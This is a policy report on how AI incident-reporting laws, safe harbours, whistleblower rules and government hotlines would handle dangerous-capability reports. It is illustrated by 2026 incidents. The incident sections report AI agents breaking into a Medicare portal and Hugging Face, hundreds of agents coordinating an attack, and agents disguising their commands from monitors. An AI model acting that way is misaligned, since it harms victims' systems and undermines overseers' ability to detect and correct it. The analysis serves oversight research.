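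China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than California's. In China, an ordinary company has four hours to tell its provincial cyberspace office, which has one more hour to tell the national agency, so Beijing could know within five hours. A Californian developer has 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state may then forward the report to the federal government, but the law doesn't require this or set a deadline for it. Even the 24-hour rule doesn't guarantee that the federal government will find out, because a developer can comply by telling any appropriate authority with jurisdiction, such as a local police force.

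New York's reporting period also starts sooner. The 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves a company more room to argue that it was still investigating. New York's wording is better because a developer gains little by delaying its conclusion. A "cannot rule out" rule for dangerous capabilities has the same advantage.

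Neither state requires much in the first report. A developer has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to report whether the danger continues, which is probably what another government would ask first. The Chinese form does cover the incident's expected course, possible further harm and requests for help. Companies that cannot assess these in time may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours.

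### What China's rules cover

The Chinese rules require fast reporting, but they focus on damage to computer networks. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that the underlying duties come from older laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The new rules set out the reporting procedure. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), incidents large enough to report include breaches that expose the personal data of more than a million citizens.

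An AI failure could still count as a reportable incident. In an official interview that the Chinese news site Huanqiu published as *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*, the regulator lists software defects and malfunctions among the possible causes, alongside attacks and human action. So a company would have to report an AI agent that wrecked an important database, but not a laboratory test showing that a model could wreck one, because the test harmed no network.

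China also has a National Emergency Response Plan, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in 2025. Chinascope's *The CCP Published “National Emergency Response Plan for Sudden Incidents”* describes it as a guideline for emergency work across the country. The plan defines a sudden incident as an unexpected event that causes *or may cause* serious social harm, so it could apply before any damage occurs. But it mainly organises the official response to emergencies and isn't a reporting rule for AI companies, so it is not in the table.

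*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk* reports that Chinese authorities are extending their four-phase emergency framework (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI, but that the prevention and warning mechanisms are still under development. A report of a dangerous capability would be most useful in those two phases. The paper suggests borrowing from the safety policies of international AI companies, which test models for dangerous capabilities before release and plan safeguards for each level of danger.

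### A stolen model

SB 53 does not require a Californian developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless the theft leads to death or injury. The RAISE Act has the same limit.

If the developer has signed the EU Code of Practice and offers the model in Europe, it has five days to report the theft to the European AI Office. The Commission could therefore be legally entitled to hear about a theft in San Francisco before US federal or California officials. A company that had just lost its most valuable asset would probably call the FBI, but that call would be voluntary, and a company worried about its share price or next funding round might wait.

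### How the laws compare with the draft treaty

Article VIII would require developers to share "insights about dangerous capabilities". The closest American equivalent is in the California and New York laws, which require companies with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of a frontier model, normally every three months. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule, but New York's office has to agree to the change.

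This would capture some test results, but slowly and incompletely. In the water-plant case, the main danger is what outsiders could do with the model, which the developer might leave out of an assessment of internal use. Both laws require large developers to publish summaries of their other risk assessments, but developers can wait until they release the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability, so a quarterly summary might have arrived after the release.

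The EU comes closer. Under the Code of Practice, a company must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and test results before placing it on the European market. The AI Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. That can give the Commission notice of a training run before it finishes, which no other duty in the table does. However, the risk report is required only for models placed on the European market, so a laboratory could keep a dangerous model for its own use without reporting on its risks.

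President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created a broader federal duty for companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, as Lee and Hedlin pointed out, no federal law has specifically required AI companies to report dangerous capabilities. Under both state laws, if Congress or a federal agency creates an equivalent incident-reporting rule, the state can accept compliance with it. Wiley Rein notes that the Trump administration prefers one federal law to a patchwork of state laws.

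Unlike the draft treaty, none of these laws requires a developer to report a competitor's suspected breach. California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and the Chinese rules encourage outside organisations and individuals to report major ones. A rival company could use these channels but would not have to.

Banks in many countries have to report suspicious transactions by their customers, which is a precedent for compulsory reporting about others. But a bank can see its customers' accounts, while an AI company knows about its rivals mostly through rumour, recruitment and published results. An AI company also gains if the authorities delay a rival's model. A treaty could reasonably limit the duty to report others to companies with direct evidence, such as a cloud provider that sees an undeclared training run on its own chips.

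### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim looked for design lessons in nine industries with long experience of incident reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From the literature on these industries and on AI governance, they drew up seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. The table applies these dimensions to the draft treaty.

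| Dimension | Options in the study | Article VIII of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Both |
| Who submits and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | States and developers submit; the recipients are unclear |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Mainly safety and security |
| Level of risk | Hazards, situations that expose people to them, near misses, or harm | All of these, with no minimum |
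| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory, but without a penalty |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Not specified |
| What happens next | Information sharing, public disclosure, audits or regulatory action | Not specified |

The most serious problem is combining learning and accountability in one system. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People share mistakes more freely when they don't expect punishment, but regulators need names and evidence to punish anyone. They suggest a separate system for each goal. This is another reason for the draft treaty to keep suspected noncompliance out of the channel for safety warnings.

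Wei and Heim see a place for mandatory reports of severe harm, with a short notice soon after discovery and the details later. Voluntary channels would add the near misses and flaws that mandatory reports are likely to leave out. One hospital study they cite found that 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody yet knows whether AI incidents follow a similar pattern, but if they do, a law like SB 53, which mostly covers deaths and injuries, will collect only a small fraction of the useful cases.

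Their evidence on vague or narrow rules is stronger. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Car manufacturers also used unclear federal requirements to avoid handing over documents about defects. A developer could similarly exploit the phrase "dangerous capabilities".

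The study also recommends common formats, so that agencies can combine reports. In US cybersecurity, which lacks them, 22 federal agencies together have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. AI developers already face different deadlines and forms in California, New York and the European Union.

Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits, and all their cases are American. They also focused on safety and rights rather than security, so their conclusions apply less directly to stolen weights than to a malfunctioning model.

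### How aviation protects people who report

A safe harbour is a rule that shields people who report promptly from some penalties. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up in 1975. The FAA can suspend pilots' licences, so it asked NASA, which has no such power, to run the system.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude, but no collision follows. The protection works like this:

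1. The pilot sends NASA a report within ten days.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, it passes the report to the responsible authorities, and the pilot gets no protection.
3. Otherwise, NASA removes the details that could identify the pilot and returns a dated receipt.
4. NASA studies the anonymous report along with others and warns the industry about recurring hazards.
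5. If the FAA finds out about the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation. But the pilot can produce the receipt, and the FAA will normally waive the fine or suspension if the mistake was not deliberate and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years.

The FAA promises not to use the report against the pilot, but it may still act on the mistake itself. A pilot therefore loses little by reporting and may gain protection if the FAA later opens a case. The system has received more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim, and has revealed hazards that didn't appear in other sources.

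Copying NASA's aviation reporting scheme does not always work. NASA runs a similar scheme for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that such a scheme would fit AI easily. AI developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, and they have almost no labour unions of the sort that help to run some of the other aviation schemes.

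Anonymity would also protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of the model would often identify the developer. An AI safe harbour would therefore have to rely on legal limits on how officials may use a report, rather than on hiding who sent it.

Under China's incident rules, a company that took proper steps to prevent, report and deal with an incident may receive a lighter penalty or none. If late, incomplete or false reporting causes significant harm, the company and the people responsible face heavier penalties. The rules do not specify how large the reduction should be, so a company has to trust the regulator to decide fairly. California and New York exempt reports from public-records requests and let developers amend them, but neither state reduces the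 penalty for a developer who comes forward early.

A better rule would protect a developer from fines for a mistake if the developer reported it within the deadline, kept its logs and helped to contain the danger. The rule would not cover deliberate wrongdoing, false reports or a second failure of the same kind, and victims could still claim compensation.

Passing the report abroad creates a further problem, because one government's safe harbour doesn't bind another. If a Californian company's AI agent broke into a German hospital, a safe harbour in California would not stop German prosecutors from using the company's own account against it. States would have to agree in the treaty to honour one another's safe harbours, at least by barring the report as evidence, though the German authorities could still use the hospital's logs.

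### Developers' objections

In US law, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects people and not corporations, so companies have little basis for objecting that a reporting duty makes them incriminate themselves. But the employee who writes the report could be confessing to a crime. A legislature can protect that employee by barring prosecutors from using the report against them, while still allowing evidence from other sources.

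Civil liability is a harder problem. Neither state law stops people who sue a developer from asking a court for its incident reports. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of lawsuits. They also cite research suggesting that companies may keep fewer records if they fear a court will see them, and investigators may need the missing records. Keeping only the report itself out of lawsuits would help with both problems. Plaintiffs could still get the underlying logs and emails, so a company could not hide evidence by attaching it to a report.

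Existing laws protect trade secrets reasonably well at home. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records laws, and California officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing reports on. The trade-secrets objection is stronger when the recipient is a foreign government, which may support a competing company or run an intelligence service that wants the model. The EU's requirement of a confidentiality arrangement is a sensible minimum. But a strategic rival's promise of confidentiality may be worth little, so it is safer to leave the method out of the message.

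Developers could also send the authority too many reports to protect themselves, just as some doctors order unnecessary tests. This risk depends on the size of the penalty. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the penalty covers. With a fine that low, a company is more likely to report too little than too much. Developers with revenue below $500 million must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in both states do not apply to them. The risk of over-reporting is greater in the EU, where a fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

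Clear thresholds and short forms for less serious cases would discourage both habits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped to shape SB 53, recommends asking for more documentation for more severe incidents. In response to the complaint about cost, it argues that companies pay to report only when something goes wrong, and that there is evidence from other fields that reporting can prevent costly incidents and recalls. A duty to report test results would cost more, because developers test constantly.

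### Protection for employees who report

Some developers will stay silent even if the law requires them to report, and an employee may then be the only other source of information. Miotti and Wasil define a whistleblower as "any individual" who reports unlawful or dangerous AI development, so contractors and outside researchers would count. The draft does not require whistleblowers to have good evidence or act in good faith. It lets each state decide what "appropriate protections" to provide, which could range from a right to compensation to only a telephone number to call.

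The only state that the definition recognises as a recipient is the one where the development takes place. An engineer in London might discover that her company is training a prohibited model in a data centre in Norway. If the training counts as taking place in Norway, she would have to report to the Norwegian government, and a report to her own would fall outside the definition. The treaty should cover a report to any State Party where the company trains the model, makes the decisions or employs the person reporting.

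California's SB 53 has the most detailed protection specifically for AI employees. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law on frontier AI or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. As in the draft treaty, the danger need not involve a breach.

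Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share the reports with directors every quarter, but not with a director whom the report accuses. If a dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, to the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

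The weakness of the special protection is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and happens to find a dangerous result may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report breaches of the law, but it is less useful for reporting a danger that involves no breach.

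New York left AI-specific whistleblower protection out of the final RAISE Act, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. Employees there have to rely on the state's general employment law. The Chinese incident rules encourage individuals to report incidents but contain no protection against retaliation.

The EU extends its 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects a wide group, including contractors, shareholders and former employees, and lets them report to the authorities without first telling the company. It also protects someone who goes to the press if the authorities failed to act or there is an imminent danger to the public. But it covers only breaches of EU law, so a report of a worrying test result that involves no breach might not qualify. It also excludes classified information.

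US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report violations, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, to federal authorities, Congress or their own company. An employee who won a case could get their job back and double their lost pay. The bill would fill the gap for Californian engineers outside the safety teams, but it would not cover reports to a foreign government or an international agency. In fact, it would encourage employees to report, among other dangers, security lapses that could let foreigners acquire advanced AI.

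### Reporting to a foreign or international body

It is usually better for an employee to report first to their own government than to an international agency. The government can send investigators, order a company to stop and protect the employee's job, while an international agency would depend on governments for all three. The government can also handle secrets lawfully. Under SB 53, the California attorney general may forward an employee's report to the federal government, which could then warn other countries.

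This fails when the government is running the dangerous project or protecting the company that does. The employee would then need the international agency, which Miotti and Wasil's draft leaves to later negotiations. *Article X* of the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It goes further. It describes individuals as a key source of information for the international agency the treaty would create, and offers them incentives and assistance as well as protection. Assistance could matter more than the right to sue, because an employee who has accused a powerful government may need to leave the country.

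Existing secrecy laws make it dangerous to send such a report. US trade-secrets law protects someone who confidentially tells a federal, state or local official about a suspected crime, but not someone who tells a foreign official. Passing on a trade secret knowing that it will benefit a foreign government can count as economic espionage, which is punishable by up to 15 years in prison. If the information concerns national defence, the Espionage Act carries even heavier penalties, and export-control law may apply to technical details. China's counter-espionage law covers documents and data related to national security even if they are not formally state secrets.

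A State Party would have to change these laws before an employee could safely use the treaty's protection. It is unlikely to allow its citizens to hand model weights or classified files to foreigners, and would have good reason to refuse. It is more likely to accept a narrower exception, under which an employee could tell designated officials at the international agency that a prohibited project exists, where it is and why it seems dangerous, but could not give them weights, code or instructions for using the capability. The agency could then ask the government for an explanation without naming its source.

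Even this exception would require a government to let its own employees report its secret projects to outsiders. States might accept the exception for civilian companies but refuse it for military laboratories, which the draft treaty already exempts from the developers' duty to report.

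## How the AI incidents of 2026 reached governments

In 2026, AI agents from several frontier developers got into other organisations' computers without permission, including, in at least one case, a foreign government's. Developers had no international duty to report AI incidents, so each decided whom to tell and when. The table gives the main dates, with a dash where a date is unclear.

| Incident | Event | Developer found out | Victim found out | A government found out | Public disclosure |
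|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | – | – | – | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Google model, three companies | May | – | – | – | September, by the press and then Google |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 11 September (email sent 10 September) | 11 September, as the victim was a government agency | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
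| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | – | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | 5 August, by Meta |
| OpenAI agent, New South Wales | About 1 October | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |

In these cases, the developer takes time to notice what its agent did, and then more time to tell someone. A reporting duty directly shortens only the second delay, because a company cannot report something it hasn't found.

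An average of these delays would mean little. The table leaves out incidents that companies kept quiet or that nobody noticed. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, so the public cases are a small share of the total. Most of the dates also come from the companies. Most of these incidents were accidents during testing or training, in which no person was trying to hide an attack. A government or criminal group with something to conceal would probably take longer to disclose an incident, if it did so at all.

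### The Medicare portal

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Researchers use its statistics portal to look up totals, such as how often patients use a medical service. In June, an unreleased OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine got into the portal without permission and read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

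The government later tabled in Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, used them to compile a timeline. The intrusion happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days later, or 84 if only the intrusion is dated in California time.

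OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. The company therefore took up to 54 days to notice it, about two-thirds of the total delay, and at least another 29 to tell the victim.

OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, a search it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on it. Without the Hugging Face break-in, the company might never have looked, and Australia would probably not have found the intrusion either. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the intrusion might have gone undiscovered if the company hadn't sent the email.

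A reporting duty would not have directly shortened that initial 54-day delay. It could even lengthen such delays, because a company whose reporting deadline starts when it discovers an incident has a reason not to look hard for one. A treaty would need to require companies to monitor agents and keep their logs, as well as to report incidents.

OpenAI says it now monitors training in real time, with an alarm that goes off when a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the hearing this had allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. This is only one case, and the account comes from the company, which badly needed a success at the time. Still, better monitoring is the obvious way to shorten the first delay.

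A deadline could have shortened only the 29 days after discovery. Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected. He now thinks it is "better to inform even with partial information". That supports sending a short first message and correcting it later. The known facts did keep changing. On 24 September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, named three other government websites that OpenAI's agents might have contacted, and his deputy, Richard Marles, said those contacts seemed normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public.

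OpenAI also had an opportunity to tell a senior minister sooner. Marles met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known about the intrusion for about three weeks by then. It is unclear whether Altman knew, but if he didn't, the company's internal reporting had failed before any government reporting process could begin.

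### From a public inbox to the prime minister

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Kwon said staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. In the email, OpenAI described what the agent had read, said there was no sign of continuing access, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The content was reasonably useful, but the address was a poor choice for reporting an intrusion into a government system.

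The warning then moved slowly through the Australian government:

- Services Australia's security team found the email on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox.
- After a weekend, the team began checking the claim on 14 September and confirmed it the next day.
- At 5:26 p.m. on 15 September, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency, heard about the incident. The portal went offline at 6 p.m.
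- Advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, received a briefing on 17 September.
- The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

Nobody seems to have ignored the warning. Staff rated its impact as low and wanted to verify and fix the flaw before telling more people. The rating was probably right for this portal, but the same delay of five and a half days from email to shutdown could be disastrous if an agent had found a way into a hospital network that others could use. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about 10 hours. If that is roughly correct, the email sat unread for longer than a serious attacker would need.

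The AI Safety Institute learned of the incident late because Services Australia treated it as an ordinary cybersecurity problem. On 19 September, a member of Gallagher's staff asked whether the agency had involved the institute. The agency's security chief replied that it hadn't, since his team had concentrated on verification and repair. Those priorities make sense, but an institute that specialises in AI could have asked the developer other questions, such as whether the same model had got into systems elsewhere. If a national authority received every AI report, the handling of a report would no longer depend on who opened the email.

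The officials also worried about publicity. On 18 September, a staff member in Gallagher's office noted press reports that OpenAI planned to publish incidents within six business days once they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about Medicare without the government's consent. A receiving government may have good reasons to delay publication, such as needing time to repair other systems, but a treaty should limit the delay, because a government that can postpone disclosure indefinitely can also hide its own failures. Albanese announced the intrusion 97 days after it happened and 14 days after OpenAI's email.

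### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later, on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI described its part in late July.

In this case the developer noticed the attack nine days after it began, much sooner than in the Medicare case, probably because Hugging Face had already detected it and raised the alarm. But only the developer could connect the attack to a particular model, and other governments needed that information to know whether the model threatened them too.

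The date of 20 July may not give a complete account of events. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an independent assessment on 26 August, after two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the researchers did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the agents' unauthorised behaviour. They mainly examined activity from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

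Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation on 9 September, claims that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. The METR assessment doesn't establish this. If Hawley is right, OpenAI noticed the misbehavior in less than nine days and took longer to disclose it than the nine-day figure implies. A reporting law can't work well if the company's own account is the only evidence of when the reporting period began, so developers should have to record when an alarm goes off and who sees it.

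Even these records can be wrong. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised at least one command it ran. METR described the problem as small-scale, but it affects the evidence a company would use to write its report.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK institute

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach became public 13 to 17 weeks after it happened, depending on the day in April. The public dates don't show how long Anthropic took to notice the breach and how long it then took to report it. Meta made its own disclosure on 5 August.

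In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Google confirmed this only in September, after a press report. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on a Ukrainian local news site, calls the Gemini incident the first known case of its kind. However, Anthropic's breaches began a month before it, and it was not the first to be disclosed either. There is no common register of incidents, so the known chronology depends on which companies have disclosed incidents so far.

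The Google case is also the clearest example of the danger of relying on voluntary disclosure. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents within a few weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, when the subject was in the news and silence had become risky. Google confirmed its case later, following a journalist's work. It may have told the three affected companies privately much sooner, but that would not have warned other potential victims.

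In August, a report came from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. When a state institute does the testing, its government doesn't have to wait for a company to report the result and can decide for itself whether to warn other countries. However, AISI depends on developers to cooperate voluntarily, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A developer that expected a damaging result could refuse access.

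That article summarises *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee lists the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses as one of ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards. Former employees of AI companies told it that contracts and financial pressure discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with legal power to pause risky training and testing. The regulator would need to receive incident reports early enough to use that power.

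### What the rules would have required

The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents make good test cases because their dates are the best documented and because they differ in scope and scale. The Medicare incident crossed a border and did little damage, while the Hugging Face incident was a much larger attack by an American company's agents on another American company.

Under the draft treaty, OpenAI's model would almost certainly have exceeded the compute limit, so the company could not legally have had it. If states had adopted only the reporting duties in Article VIII, the Medicare intrusion might have counted as an "insight" about a dangerous capability, although Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated". If so, OpenAI would have had to share it through a channel whose recipient the draft does not name. The recipient would presumably have been the US government, which would have told Australia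 over the leaders' hotline. The draft sets no deadline, so 83 days would have been acceptable.

This route has one more step than an email from the company to the victim. No American official appears in Information Age's timeline up to 19 September. But a call on the hotline would have reached the prime minister's office at once, avoiding the nine days the warning took to move up from a public inbox. As in the invented hospital case, it is probably best to send both messages.

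No law then in force clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion to anyone. Because nobody died or was injured, California's law would have applied only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. New York's law had not taken effect. The EU's duties cover models on the European market, and this model was internal. Australia had no rule either, and OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the hearing that they could choose whether to notify, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

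A deadline would have made a moderate difference. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of discovery, the notice would have arrived by 15 August, 57 days after the intrusion instead of 83. With a 15-day limit, it would have arrived by 27 August. Either deadline would have applied only if the reporting trigger covered unauthorised access without serious harm, like the one Triolo proposed for the United States and China.

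The Hugging Face attack fits Article VIII more easily. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack. This is evidence of a dangerous capability on almost any reading of the article, so the United States would have had to report it even though both companies are American. Other countries could then have checked their own laboratories for similar behaviour.

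California's deception clause might also have applied, because some agents disguised their commands. That would depend on whether the deception materially raised catastrophic risk and whether the test was designed to provoke it. If the clause applied and OpenAI discovered the deception on 20 July, its report to the state was due by 4 August. The company had already disclosed the incident publicly by then, so the deadline would not have led to an earlier warning. The report would have created an official record, but no foreign government was entitled to a copy.

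Whether OpenAI had to notify the EU is less certain. Hawley's letter attributes 95% of the attack activity to an internal model, which the EU's reporting duties probably don't cover. If a released model also took part, OpenAI might have had to report to the European AI Office. Whether an agent runs on a released model could thus determine whether the EU learns of an attack, even though the agent would be equally dangerous to a European company either way.

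### Australia's response

At the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He promised notice "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it found any. Companies have some reason to prefer a common rule, since a developer that discloses alone gets all the bad publicity.

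In early advice to Albanese on 12 October, the parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This deals with both delays, because an expert with access to the logs could notice an intrusion and tell the government without waiting for the company's approval.

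The government responded on 10 November by accepting all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that don't "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports. The legislation is due in 2027. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a specialist blog, only tells the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The length of the reporting period and the definition of an incident are still undecided.

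The review also suggests protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, and exploring a new criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. These proposals conflict, because a company's prompt report could be used as evidence to prosecute it.

The committee's final report partly resolves this. It recommends that regulators should not be able to penalise a company using information it had to hand over about possible unauthorised activity, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish the company on other evidence. This resembles the protection that American pilots receive and seems the right balance for accidents. But this rule might not restrain prosecutors, so the new offence would need a matching limit.

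The report's 46 recommendations include clear deadlines for reporting incidents and "employee-like access" to the laboratories for independent evaluators. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. An evaluator in San Francisco might then spot an intrusion into an Australian server within hours. Australia would benefit only if the company, and possibly the US government, agreed to let the evaluator pass the news on.

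## How a crisis line between governments works

A government that wants to pass on such news still needs a reliable way to deliver it. OpenAI's warning about Medicare sat unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. Hotlines should prevent that kind of delay, and governments have used them for more than sixty years. The equipment has mostly worked, but getting the people at each end to use it has been harder.

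### The Washington–Moscow line of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated largely through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by messenger. According to the ambassador's account, retold in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), the embassy could only pray that the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office and not stop to chat with a girl on the way. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how Kennedy's advisers also received contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess at his intentions.

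In December 1962, the United States proposed a direct link with the Soviet Union for emergencies. The link was intended for a military crisis that moved too fast for normal consultation, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

The Moscow-Washington hotline connected teletype machines, which print typed messages at the far end, rather than red telephones. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, explain that planners rejected a telephone because leaders on a live call might lose their temper, phrase something badly or act in haste, and interpreters might mistranslate them. Text gave the recipient time to think before answering.

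The agreement (FAS, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 1963) deals mostly with practical matters. Each government ran its own end of the link and had to ensure "prompt delivery" of messages to its head of government, though the text doesn't define "prompt". Soldiers staffed the American terminal, and civilians staffed the Soviet one. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier.

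Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiver translated the message. The receiver therefore always had the sender's exact words and could check them if the meaning was in doubt. However, each terminal needed a translator on hand at all hours.

Both ends also had encoding machines. Each government prepared the key tapes the other needed to decode its messages and delivered them through the embassies. If a message decoded into readable text, that was good evidence it came from the other government, because a stranger who tapped the cable would not have the tapes.

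Engineers later added satellite circuits, fax and email, but the line remained vulnerable. Miller cites a Harvard group that warned in 1983 that it might not survive anything beyond the most limited nuclear exchange. An AI line has a similar weakness if it runs over the public internet, because the incident it is meant for might be an attack on the internet.

### How leaders used it

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the line during the Cold War. The best documented is the Six-Day War of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 messages, none longer than 500 words.

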